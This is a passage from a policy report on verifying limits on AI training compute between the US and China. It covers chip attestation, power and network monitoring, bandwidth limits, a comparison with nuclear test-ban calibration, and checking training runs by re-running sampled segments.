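| Location check | Put a small computer with the chip's key near the inspector's server |
| Usage meter | Leave some operations out of the count |

In each case the signature would be mathematically valid and would prove that someone with a Huawei key had signed the report, but not that the report was true. China would have the same difficulty with the Nvidia chips in American data centres, because it would have to trust an American company's signature. The Nvidia chips that remain in China therefore help only the American inspectors.

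Even the American inspectors can't rely on those chips completely, because the owner has physical possession of them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and was far less capable than what a state could afford, they read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. They could then make work on an Nvidia GPU appear protected when it was not.

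Little is publicly known about the security features of Chinese accelerators. Huawei's documentation describes secure boot for some Ascend products. In 2024, researchers at its Zurich laboratory published a design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator encrypts the model and data, prevents the host computer's software from accessing them, and attests to the task it is running. The design shows that Huawei has the expertise to build attestation, but not whether the Ascend 910Cs in Chinese data centres have it. Server processors from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon can already attest to the software in a virtual machine, using certificates that lead back to Hygon's own root key.

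Chinese chips may also use different cryptography. China has its own standards for signatures (SM2), hashes (SM3) and encryption (SM4), and requires approved Chinese cryptography in many government and critical systems. American federal agencies must use algorithms approved by the US standards institute. The difference is mostly an inconvenience, because the Chinese algorithms are public and international standards include them. An inspector can install software that checks SM2 signatures, or a chip could sign each report twice, once under each country's standard.

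A weakness in the underlying mathematics would be more serious. McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that in early December the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, because advances in AI put current systems at risk. SM2 and the signatures on Nvidia's chips both depend on the difficulty of the same type of elliptic-curve problem. A method that broke one would probably threaten the other, and a signature scheme built into a chip's circuits may be impossible to replace.

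### Why the buyer of a shared chip fears the seller

If both countries used the same American chip, the inspecting state would at least understand it. But China would have to run its AI industry on hardware that its rival might be able to track or switch off. Chinese officials raised this fear about Nvidia's H20.

On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted to require tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hardware kill switches would help hackers, and that chips do not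 and should not have them. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs".

The Chinese authorities published no evidence of a backdoor, and they had a commercial motive to discourage purchases of foreign chips. But Nvidia couldn't supply the proof the newspaper wanted, because nobody can show from the outside that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices, in the packaging or the servers, so they don't show that the chips were compromised, but they made the suspicion harder to dismiss.

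The lawmakers' plan became the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The bill was milder than what Foster had described. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left other measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study.

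The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose the mechanism and that periodic on-site audits would count. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) also lists certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. The law might therefore add no new function to the chips.

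Congress has not yet passed the bill but is close to doing so. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year. Beijing had already denounced them in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

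The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but it already sells software that could do some of this tracking. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reporting). A year later, Faisal reports, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt the software, which can support US government audits. A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that a monitoring function that is voluntary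 at purchase may later become compulsory.

In 1978, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the signatures used to authenticate messages could also carry hidden information. The United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Moscow needed the silos' messages to carry signatures that the Americans could not forge, but ten bits hidden in those signatures would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000. If a rival supplied an AI chip's signing circuit, the circuit could leak ten bits in each report in the same way, and 26 reports would be enough to give away a 256-bit encryption key.

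### Open designs and images of the circuit

Both countries could instead adopt a security circuit whose full design is public. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list several open-source projects as possible starting points, including the root-of-trust designs OpenTitan and Caliptra. Aarne and Petrie expect a patient, open review to produce more secure circuits than commercial chipmakers do, because chipmakers hurry to release new products and their customers can't judge security well.

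A public design can still contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite two American encryption standards as examples of suspected sabotage: DES, from the 1970s, and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers later found that the US government's secret changes to DES's internal tables had strengthened it against an attack that was not yet public, although the government had also pressed for a short key. The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, however, was real, and the American standards institute withdrew the generator in 2014. Aarne and Petrie propose that both countries make the designers justify every choice, or design the circuit together from the beginning.

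Publishing a security circuit's design also leaves the rest of the chip undisclosed. Huawei or Nvidia could build the agreed circuit correctly and add a route around it elsewhere on the chip. Inspectors would need to check finished chips by choosing some at random, removing their layers one at a time and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chips, but the sample could be small. If Huawei had altered 48,000 chips out of a million, enough for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a random sample of 61 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

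The comparison is much harder than the sampling. Endres Puschner and colleagues, from two German research institutes, tested the comparison in 2022 on four chips. They introduced 40 small differences between the chips and their design files, then searched for these differences in microscope images. They found all of them in the three chips with larger features but missed three in the most advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometre process. They also had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small blocks that make up a circuit. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. SMIC makes Ascend dies with a 7-nanometre process, whose finer details are harder to photograph.

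A chip can be sabotaged without changing its wiring. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which could make the chip's keys predictable to the saboteur. A year later, another team detected such changes with more elaborate microscopy. Baker and colleagues still consider matching a scanned layout to its declared design an open problem.

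Even with better microscopes, an image of the circuit couldn't show whether the maker kept a copy of a private key. It would also reveal the maker's chip design and manufacturing methods, which China and the United States would both be reluctant to share.

### Guarantee processors from rival suppliers

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposal to put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's work, report on it, and in some versions block work that broke agreed rules. A three-part report on the idea, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, appeared in June 2025. Aarne and Petrie, who wrote the part on international security, suggest two ways for rivals to share the work if they can't agree on one design.

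In one version, each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor, and all data pass through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Exploiting a hidden flaw in the Chinese processor would then work only if the American one had a matching flaw. The extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which Aarne and Petrie consider tolerable, though they leave the technical details open. One new risk is that either supplier could build in a deliberate mismatch and use it to lock the other country's chips at any time. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps one country's enclosure inside the other's.

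In the other version, each bloc builds the enclosure for its rival's chips. The builder has a strong incentive to make the enclosure hard to open, and it would have trouble exploiting a backdoor because it would have no later access to the chips. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor itself, because a flaw in the processor's licensing function could let the builder restrict the other bloc's chips.

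If each chip runs on a licence that needs fresh approval from both governments, either government can shut down the other's AI industry by withholding approval. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which removes that threat. But if the inspected state is one of those parties, it can veto action against its own violation.

None of these designs is ready for use between rivals, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones, so existing data centres would need devices attached outside the chip.

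### Signed reports as supplementary evidence

Attestation is most useful against a company that breaks the rules without its government's help. If Beijing wanted to enforce a limit on a Chinese developer, Huawei would have no reason to forge the developer's reports, and attestation on Ascend chips could expose a violation. An American inspector would still have to assume that Beijing wanted to enforce the limit.

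Chip keys could also strengthen the registry. Inspectors could record each chip's public key at the packaging plant, along with the number engraved on the package. Later they could challenge every registered chip at a site at the same moment, using a server inside the building. This would quickly expose an owner who had moved chips elsewhere, but not a maker that had kept copies of the keys.

Signed usage records are useful even if the inspecting state doesn't trust them, because they commit the inspected state to a detailed account that it can't later change. START I, for example, required both countries to broadcast the measurements their missiles made during test flights, generally without encryption, and to hand over recordings afterwards. Each side could compare the recordings with the signals its own antennas had received. AI inspectors could similarly compare a chip's signed meter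 readings with the electricity its data centre used, so a state that falsified the meters would have to make every reading match instruments it did not control.

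## Measuring declared data centres with sensors and network taps

Inspectors who don't trust a chip's own records can attach instruments to it. A meter on the power cable measures how much electricity the chip uses, and a tap on the network cable copies the data it exchanges with other chips. To work out how much computation the chip did from its electricity use, inspectors have to know how the two are related on that machine, and nearly everything published on the subject concerns Nvidia's machines.

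### From electricity to operations

Compute accounting means checking that the work a data centre declares is enough to explain everything its chips did. The inspected state lists its training runs and inference, and inspectors calculate how many operations these required. They then estimate from the meters how many operations the chips performed. A large surplus suggests undeclared work. The conversion is:

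operations = (energy used − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

An H100 that draws 700 watts at 40% utilisation does about 396 trillion operations per second, so each operation uses about 1.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), including a share of the electricity the chip uses even when idle. In 100 days its meter would record 1,680 kilowatt-hours, which corresponds to 3.4 × 10²¹ operations.

The energy per operation varies widely even on a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. An operation used up to 19.5 picojoules on 32-bit numbers and as little as 0.79 on 8-bit numbers. Even among operations on 16-bit numbers, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change from one number to the next.

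This range gives a dishonest operator room to hide work. Inspectors can't object if the declared work, at its highest plausible cost, would explain the whole meter reading. If the work was really cheaper, the difference could have paid for something else. The most that the energy reading could conceal is:

hidden operations = (range in cost × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

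Suppose the declared work fills 42% of an A100's 16-bit capacity. The energy used per declared operation can vary by 1.09 picojoules, and a hidden operation adds as little as 0.51 picojoules if it uses 8-bit numbers. The variation could therefore hide about two 8-bit operations for each declared one. With the uncertainty in overhead included, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast. This worst case sets every value in the cheater's favour. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times the 16-bit capacity.

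Inspectors can lower the limit by finding out more about the declared work:

| What inspectors know besides the power reading | Most hidden work, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Format, and energy cost measured on nearly identical chips | 0.34 |
| Format, and energy cost measured on another company's chips | 0.54 |
| Nearly identical chips, with further assumptions about idle power and the kind of work hidden | 0.059 |

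Inspectors would measure energy use by repeating the declared work on their own machines. When the experimenters tried three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. Nobody has measured the gap between two companies' chips, so the figure of 0.54 assumes an error of 0.2 picojoules, or 10–20% of the energy used by a 16-bit operation. For the last three rows, inspectors also need to know the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage and so uses more energy per operation. Inspectors have no deployed method for establishing the clock speed without trusting the chip, and if they don't know the speed, the limit stays at about 1.

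The limits are lower if the hidden work is 16-bit training. Kimpson and colleagues give 0.23 for nearly identical chips, and their formula gives about 0.35 with the larger error assumed for another company's chips. Inspectors could use these lower limits for Huawei's Ascend 910C, because its 8-bit mode is poorly suited to training. They would have to plan for the higher limits with the H100 and the Ascend 950, which can train with 8-bit numbers.

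### What a 15% error could hide

Suppose better instruments reduced the error to 15% at a site with 100,000 H100-class chips. Work equivalent to 15,000 chips could then go unnoticed, provided that the declared work left that much capacity free. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips could do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 15 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit in the agreement:

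| Limit on a training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Largest acceptable error at a site of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft treaty) | 290 | 0.3% |

With an error of 15%, inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at this site unless the operator trained with 8-bit numbers, but the same error would be too large across a whole country. Random errors at different sites partly cancel out, but if inspectors misjudge how much energy a type of chip uses for a given amount of computing, their estimates for every site that uses it will be wrong in the same direction. In a country with a million such chips, an error of 15% could hide five simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Better meters wouldn't reduce this kind of error. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit the early years of an agreement, when a dangerous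 model still requires a large share of a country's computing.

Inspectors can also compare the time declared work took with the time it should have taken, but they need to know the best utilisation the hardware can achieve. If inspectors took Huawei's reported 30% as the best possible and its engineers had since reached 40%, the declared work would take only three quarters of the expected time. At a site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, that would free the equivalent of 25,000 chips, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

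Overestimating an operator's efficiency would lead to a false accusation. If inspectors assumed 40% and an honest operator achieved only 30%, a quarter of the site's time would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping these operators improve their efficiency, perhaps in return for payment. Between the United States and China, that would mean American engineers teaching Chinese companies to use Ascend chips more efficiently, which would work against the purpose of American export controls.

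A few meters at the site entrance would be cheap, but they would also record the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. A meter on each chip would avoid this but could require changes to every server. A meter on each rack is a compromise. With any of these options, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and check that the cooling equipment matches the recorded power.

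### Recognising training from its power pattern

Moment-to-moment changes in a chip's power use can show what kind of work it is doing. In inference, a chip only runs the model forwards, while in training it also works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and then updates the parameters.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The software still detected training in at least 99% of the recordings for three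 of the disguises. For the fourth, it detected 48–88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule for detecting the parameter update.

There is some evidence that these patterns carry over from one chip to another. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested nine Nvidia chip models, using once-a-second readings from the chips' own counters, such as power, temperature and memory use. Software fitted to eight of the chip models recognised undisguised training on the ninth with at least 99% accuracy. But software fitted to a single consumer chip was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. Fitting the software to a variety of chips therefore seems to matter more than including the exact chip being monitored. However, the study tested only Nvidia chips, and its readings came from software that an operator could alter unless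 the hardware protected them.

Another approach needs no examples from other chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to an H200 during its declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitoring software raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters. A real data centre would have many more kinds of declared work to record.

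Kimpson also tried two published classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted to recordings from the same type of chip. One labelled all of the ordinary prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. If classifiers can fail this badly when only the workload changes, inspectors shouldn't assume that a classifier fitted to Nvidia chips will work on Ascend chips.

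A meter for a whole facility is easier to install than one for each chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this signal. Its method needed only two meter readings a second to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of the eight disguises tested regularly escaped detection in five-minute observations, but observing for a whole day caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. Small experiments suggested that a run disguised this way would need 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

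These results come from simulated data, and the rhythm depends on the model, the chips and the links between chips. Equipment that smooths the power supply to protect the electricity grid could also hide the signal from a meter at the site entrance. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold with recordings made at the facility when it is known not to be training.

### Tapping an Nvidia rack and a Huawei supernode

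A network tap could show more than a power meter, since analysts could compare the messages themselves with the declared program or use them to repeat part of the computation. To do this they must reach the cable, decode the protocol and know what traffic to expect, and each of these depends on the stack. Company specifications and estimates by SemiAnalysis give the following comparison between Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei calls a supernode:

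| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 72 chips in one rack | 384 chips in 12 racks, with 4 more for switches |
| Short-range links | NVLink, over about 5,000 copper cables | UnifiedBus, over optical fibre |
| Data each chip can send | 0.9 terabytes per second | About 0.35 terabytes per second |
| Total for the system | 65 terabytes per second | 134 terabytes per second |
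| Rated 16-bit speed | 180 petaFLOP/s | 307 petaFLOP/s |
| Power | About 145 kilowatts | About 560 kilowatts |
| Energy per rated operation | 0.8 picojoules | 1.8 picojoules |

Huawei's optical links are probably easier to tap than Nvidia's copper ones. A splitter in a fibre can divert part of the light to a recorder without interrupting the signal, if the link has enough light to spare. Very fast copper links have no equally simple splitter, so a tap would have to receive and resend each signal or sit inside Nvidia's own switches. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chips.

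Inspectors would also have to decode the traffic they tap. Nvidia has not published the full NVLink protocol. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would open the specifications for UnifiedBus 2.0, but the CloudMatrix 384 uses an earlier version. If the operator encrypts the links, the inspectors' equipment would need the key to read the traffic, and sharing the key could weaken the data centre's security.

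Analysts also need to know what traffic looks like when a data centre is complying. When chips combine their results, Nvidia's and Huawei's communication libraries divide the data into messages differently, so the same PyTorch program produces different traffic on each. The volumes are so large that analysts can record only a sample. At full speed, recording one message in a million from an Nvidia rack would still take 5.6 terabytes of storage a day, and the supernode would need about twice as much.

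Inspectors could instead tap only the links between racks or supernodes, and one tap design could serve both sides where both use Ethernet. These taps would miss traffic that stays within a rack or supernode. Huawei's supernodes are larger than Nvidia's racks, so the taps would miss more of the traffic in a Chinese run. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 161 Nvidia racks or 94 CloudMatrix supernodes. Baker and colleagues think these taps might supplement repeating the work, but doubt that taps alone could verify it.

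### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Inspectors may not need to read a data centre's traffic if they can limit its volume. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Links inside each group stay fast, but the connection to the outside carries only enough data for inference. They consider this one of the more promising ways to prevent large training runs, because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

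The method relies on the fact that training across groups of chips requires sending far more data between them than generating text does. If each of 128 chips generates 1,000 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, the group sends out about half a megabyte per second. A limit of five megabytes per second, ten times higher, would leave room for prompts. To jointly train a model with 100 billion parameters, groups would have to exchange a correction for each parameter. At two bytes each, the corrections total 200 gigabytes, which would take 11 hours to send under that limit. Conventional training makes such an exchange every few seconds.

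Training methods that need less communication weaken this limit. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips exchange results every 500 steps or so instead of every step. At that rate, an 11-hour transfer might slow a run without making it impractical. The original experiments used small models and usually eight groups, whereas a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need more than 200 groups of 128 H100s. Negotiators would still have to set the limit with these methods in mind. The limit also can't stop groups from producing text for reinforcement learning elsewhere, because that text looks like ordinary inference output.

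A group of 128 chips doesn't match either country's equipment. It is larger than Nvidia's 72-chip rack but would split a CloudMatrix supernode into three groups. That could interfere with legitimate inference, since DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes spreading text generation over at least 320 chips. If negotiators instead drew the boundary around each company's standard system, a supernode at 40% utilisation could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 94 days without any outside connection, while an Nvidia rack would need 161 days. A fairer rule would set the same total computing speed for every group.

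The boundary would also be easier to guard around an Nvidia rack than around a Huawei supernode. NVLink's copper cables work only over a few metres, so they can't secretly connect distant racks. Huawei's optical fibres already run between racks and could reach the next room, so inspectors would need to account for every optical port on a supernode and seal the unused ones.

### What the pilots have tested

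Besides its pilot with network taps on a rack of H200s, Amodo is working on packet hashing, which reduces each message to a short fingerprint so that a tap doesn't have to store all the data. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson have published results from recordings made on an instrumented H200 that Amodo hosts. At Lucid Computing's H100 testbed, the government-funded team that attacks the checks also has authority over the test plan, which makes it harder for Lucid to choose only easy tests. Amodo describes both pilots as work in progress and gives no detection rates for either.

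None of this work used Chinese hardware, and there appears to be no published test of a power monitor, network tap or bandwidth limit for verification on an Ascend or any other Chinese accelerator. Huawei's management software reports power, temperature and utilisation, so researchers could repeat Rahman and Tajdari's experiment without new sensors. American laboratories have had a legal reason for caution, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend 910-series chips could breach export controls, though it made an exception for technical evaluation.

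The basic pattern of training will probably be visible on an Ascend chip, because training involves a forward pass, a backward pass and an update on any chip. The energy per operation, the rhythm and the false-alarm rate are much less likely to carry over from other chips, and an inspector would need those numbers.

### Nevada and Kazakhstan

American and Soviet seismologists once faced the same problem with nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Each side had to judge the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded far away. But an explosion of the same size produced stronger waves from the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan than from the American site in Nevada, because the hotter rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the old, cold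 rock beneath Kazakhstan.

Seismologists related an explosion's magnitude, m, to its yield in kilotons, Y. Typical formulas for the two sites are:

Nevada: m = 4.05 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

An explosion of 150 kilotons, the legal limit, had a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An American who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh explosion would have calculated a yield of about 510 kilotons, more than three times the limit. A Soviet seismologist who applied the Kazakh formula to American tests would have calculated a yield of 44 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test, and an illegal test of 510 kilotons would have seemed to comply.

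American officials corrected for the difference between the two sites, but specialists disagreed about how large the correction should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the correction was too small, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

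To address this difficulty, the treaty's protocol required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some tests for calibration, but only after ratification. The United States held back from ratifying because it doubted that it could verify the limit, so the exchange that might have removed the doubt never began.

The two governments broke this deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both explosions were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The American team used CORRTEX, a method in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield, and the deep rock between the two countries doesn't affect this measurement. Seismologists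 could then compare the yield with the magnitude recorded at distant stations. Each side also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests.

A new protocol in June 1990 let each country take its own measurements at the other's site when a planned test exceeded 50 kilotons, and record such tests at seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed and seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

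### Joint calibration runs for AI chips

Inspectors could misjudge a data centre's computing power from its electricity use if they assume that it is as efficient as a site with different chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has Nvidia chips, uses 0.85. An inspector who applied the Colossus 2 figure to Horinger's 170 megawatts would calculate 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, and might accuse China of hiding computing power that doesn't exist. Applying the Horinger figure to Colossus 2 would give 450,000 instead of 1.1 million, missing more than half of the site's capacity.

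The equivalent of the Joint Verification Experiment would be a series of calibration runs, with American instruments on a Chinese machine and Chinese instruments on an American one. The test programs would need a known number of operations. Matrix multiplication is suitable because multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows by the standard method takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion, operations on any chip. Inspectors could supply the matrices on the day and check the results, so that the host couldn't skip the work. They would measure the energy used for each number format and clock speed, then repeat the measurements during training and inference with an openly available model. Network taps could record traffic during the same runs.

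The host would have a reason to make its machines look inefficient. If an Ascend chip appeared to need 15% more energy per operation than it did, Chinese data centres could later do 15% more work than inspectors calculated. The host could create this error by running undeclared work during the calibration. In Kimpson's experiments, a small amount of training in the reference recordings made the monitor miss some hidden training later, with no increase in false alarms to reveal the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the racks themselves and control what ran on them. They could also buy Ascend servers, test them at home and use the most efficient result from any source, much as SALT II counted every missile of a type as carrying the highest number of warheads tested on that type.

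A reference from a single session would not be enough, because Kimpson used one and wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also periodically run known training in forms that closely resemble the declared work, to confirm that the monitor still detects it.

A new compiler or firmware version can change an AI chip's efficiency overnight, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same after 1988. The two states would therefore have to repeat the runs after major updates and for every new type of chip. Each round would also reveal how well each side's hardware performs, which both governments would prefer to keep secret.

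Even good calibration leaves some error, and the test ban negotiators planned for that. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but that either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI agreement could treat small surpluses in compute accounting the same way, with a margin based on the error found in the calibration runs. The two countries could start those runs before they agree on any limit, to avoid the deadlock that delayed the test ban.

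## Checking a computation by re-running it on different hardware

Meters and network taps can show roughly how much computing a data centre did, but they can't confirm that it did the work its owner declared. Inspectors can check that by repeating part of the work and comparing the results, without having to trust the chips that did it originally. But the method relies on accurately declared work giving the same result when it is repeated, and chips of different designs rarely produce exactly the same numbers.

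### Sampling a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out the method for training. A training run produces a long series of versions of a model, and the training program calculates each one from the previous version and the next portion of data. The check has four steps:

1. During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and the training program's other working numbers. It also keeps the code and the data, in the order the program used them.
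2. The developer gives the inspecting state a hash of every record. The hashes don't reveal the model, but they stop the developer from changing its records later.
3. Only then do inspectors choose some segments at random. A segment is the work between two checkpoints. Because the choice comes last, a developer that falsifies records can't know which ones inspectors will check.
4. Inspectors load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end.

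Shavit also proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters it is working on, so that inspectors could look for the snapshot in the developer's records. Inspectors who don't trust the chips could compare the records with data from network taps instead. For inference, each answer to a user can count as a segment.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is:

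chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

As with the chip registry, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching false records that cover 1% of a site's work, however much work the site did. But at a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, 1% of the work done in 100 days is 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3's training took. Inspectors would need about 1,000 checks at that site to have a 95% chance of catching false records that cover 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

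The computing needed for this check depends mainly on the length of the segments. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original computing, or about 870 H100s running for 100 days. With 100,000 segments, repeating 300 would take only about 87 H100s over the same period, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. A checkpoint for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up about 5.4 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would take up about 54 petabytes.

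### Why two chips give different answers

Different chips can get different results from the same calculation because they round. A chip that kept three significant digits would calculate (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it would round 1004 down to 1000 after each addition. It would calculate 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because 1008 rounds up. Real accelerators keep more digits, but each number in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms, and different machines add the terms in different orders.

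The chip's circuits determine part of the order in which numbers are added. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how Nvidia's tensor cores add 16 products of 16-bit numbers to a running total. An A100 adds the first eight products and then the other eight, while an H100 adds all 16 at once. Suppose the running total is zero, the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is a billionth, and the rest are zero. On the A100, the 1 and −1 cancel before the ninth product is added, so the answer is a billionth. The H100 lines up every product with the largest one and cuts off any digits too small to fit, so its answer is zero.

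No standard prevents different chips from giving different results for the same computation. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), the matrix circuits in AI chips don't comply with IEEE 754, the international standard for computer arithmetic, and each company's circuits behave differently. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same text through the same model on seven Nvidia products. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200, but results differed between every other pair.

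Software determines the rest of the order. Nvidia's library of matrix kernels selects one based on the sizes of the matrices, and a new version may select a different one. Cankaya found that intermediate results on A100s changed by 1–5% between CUDA versions 11.8 and 12.1.

The number of requests a server handles at once can also change the result. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch. Bigger batches produce bigger matrices, for which the server may use a different kernel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable token.

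In Cankaya's tests, the number format had the largest effect, followed by the kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to the others) and then the type of chip. Batch size and how the operator split the model across chips mattered less.

Almost none of this variation is random. When Cankaya kept the chip type, software, number format and batch size the same, repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit. The only exceptions were a few kernels for models stored as whole numbers, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. So inspectors can, in principle, predict a computation's rounding errors if they know all the conditions it ran under. Otherwise, they have to accept approximate matches.

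### Accepting results that are close

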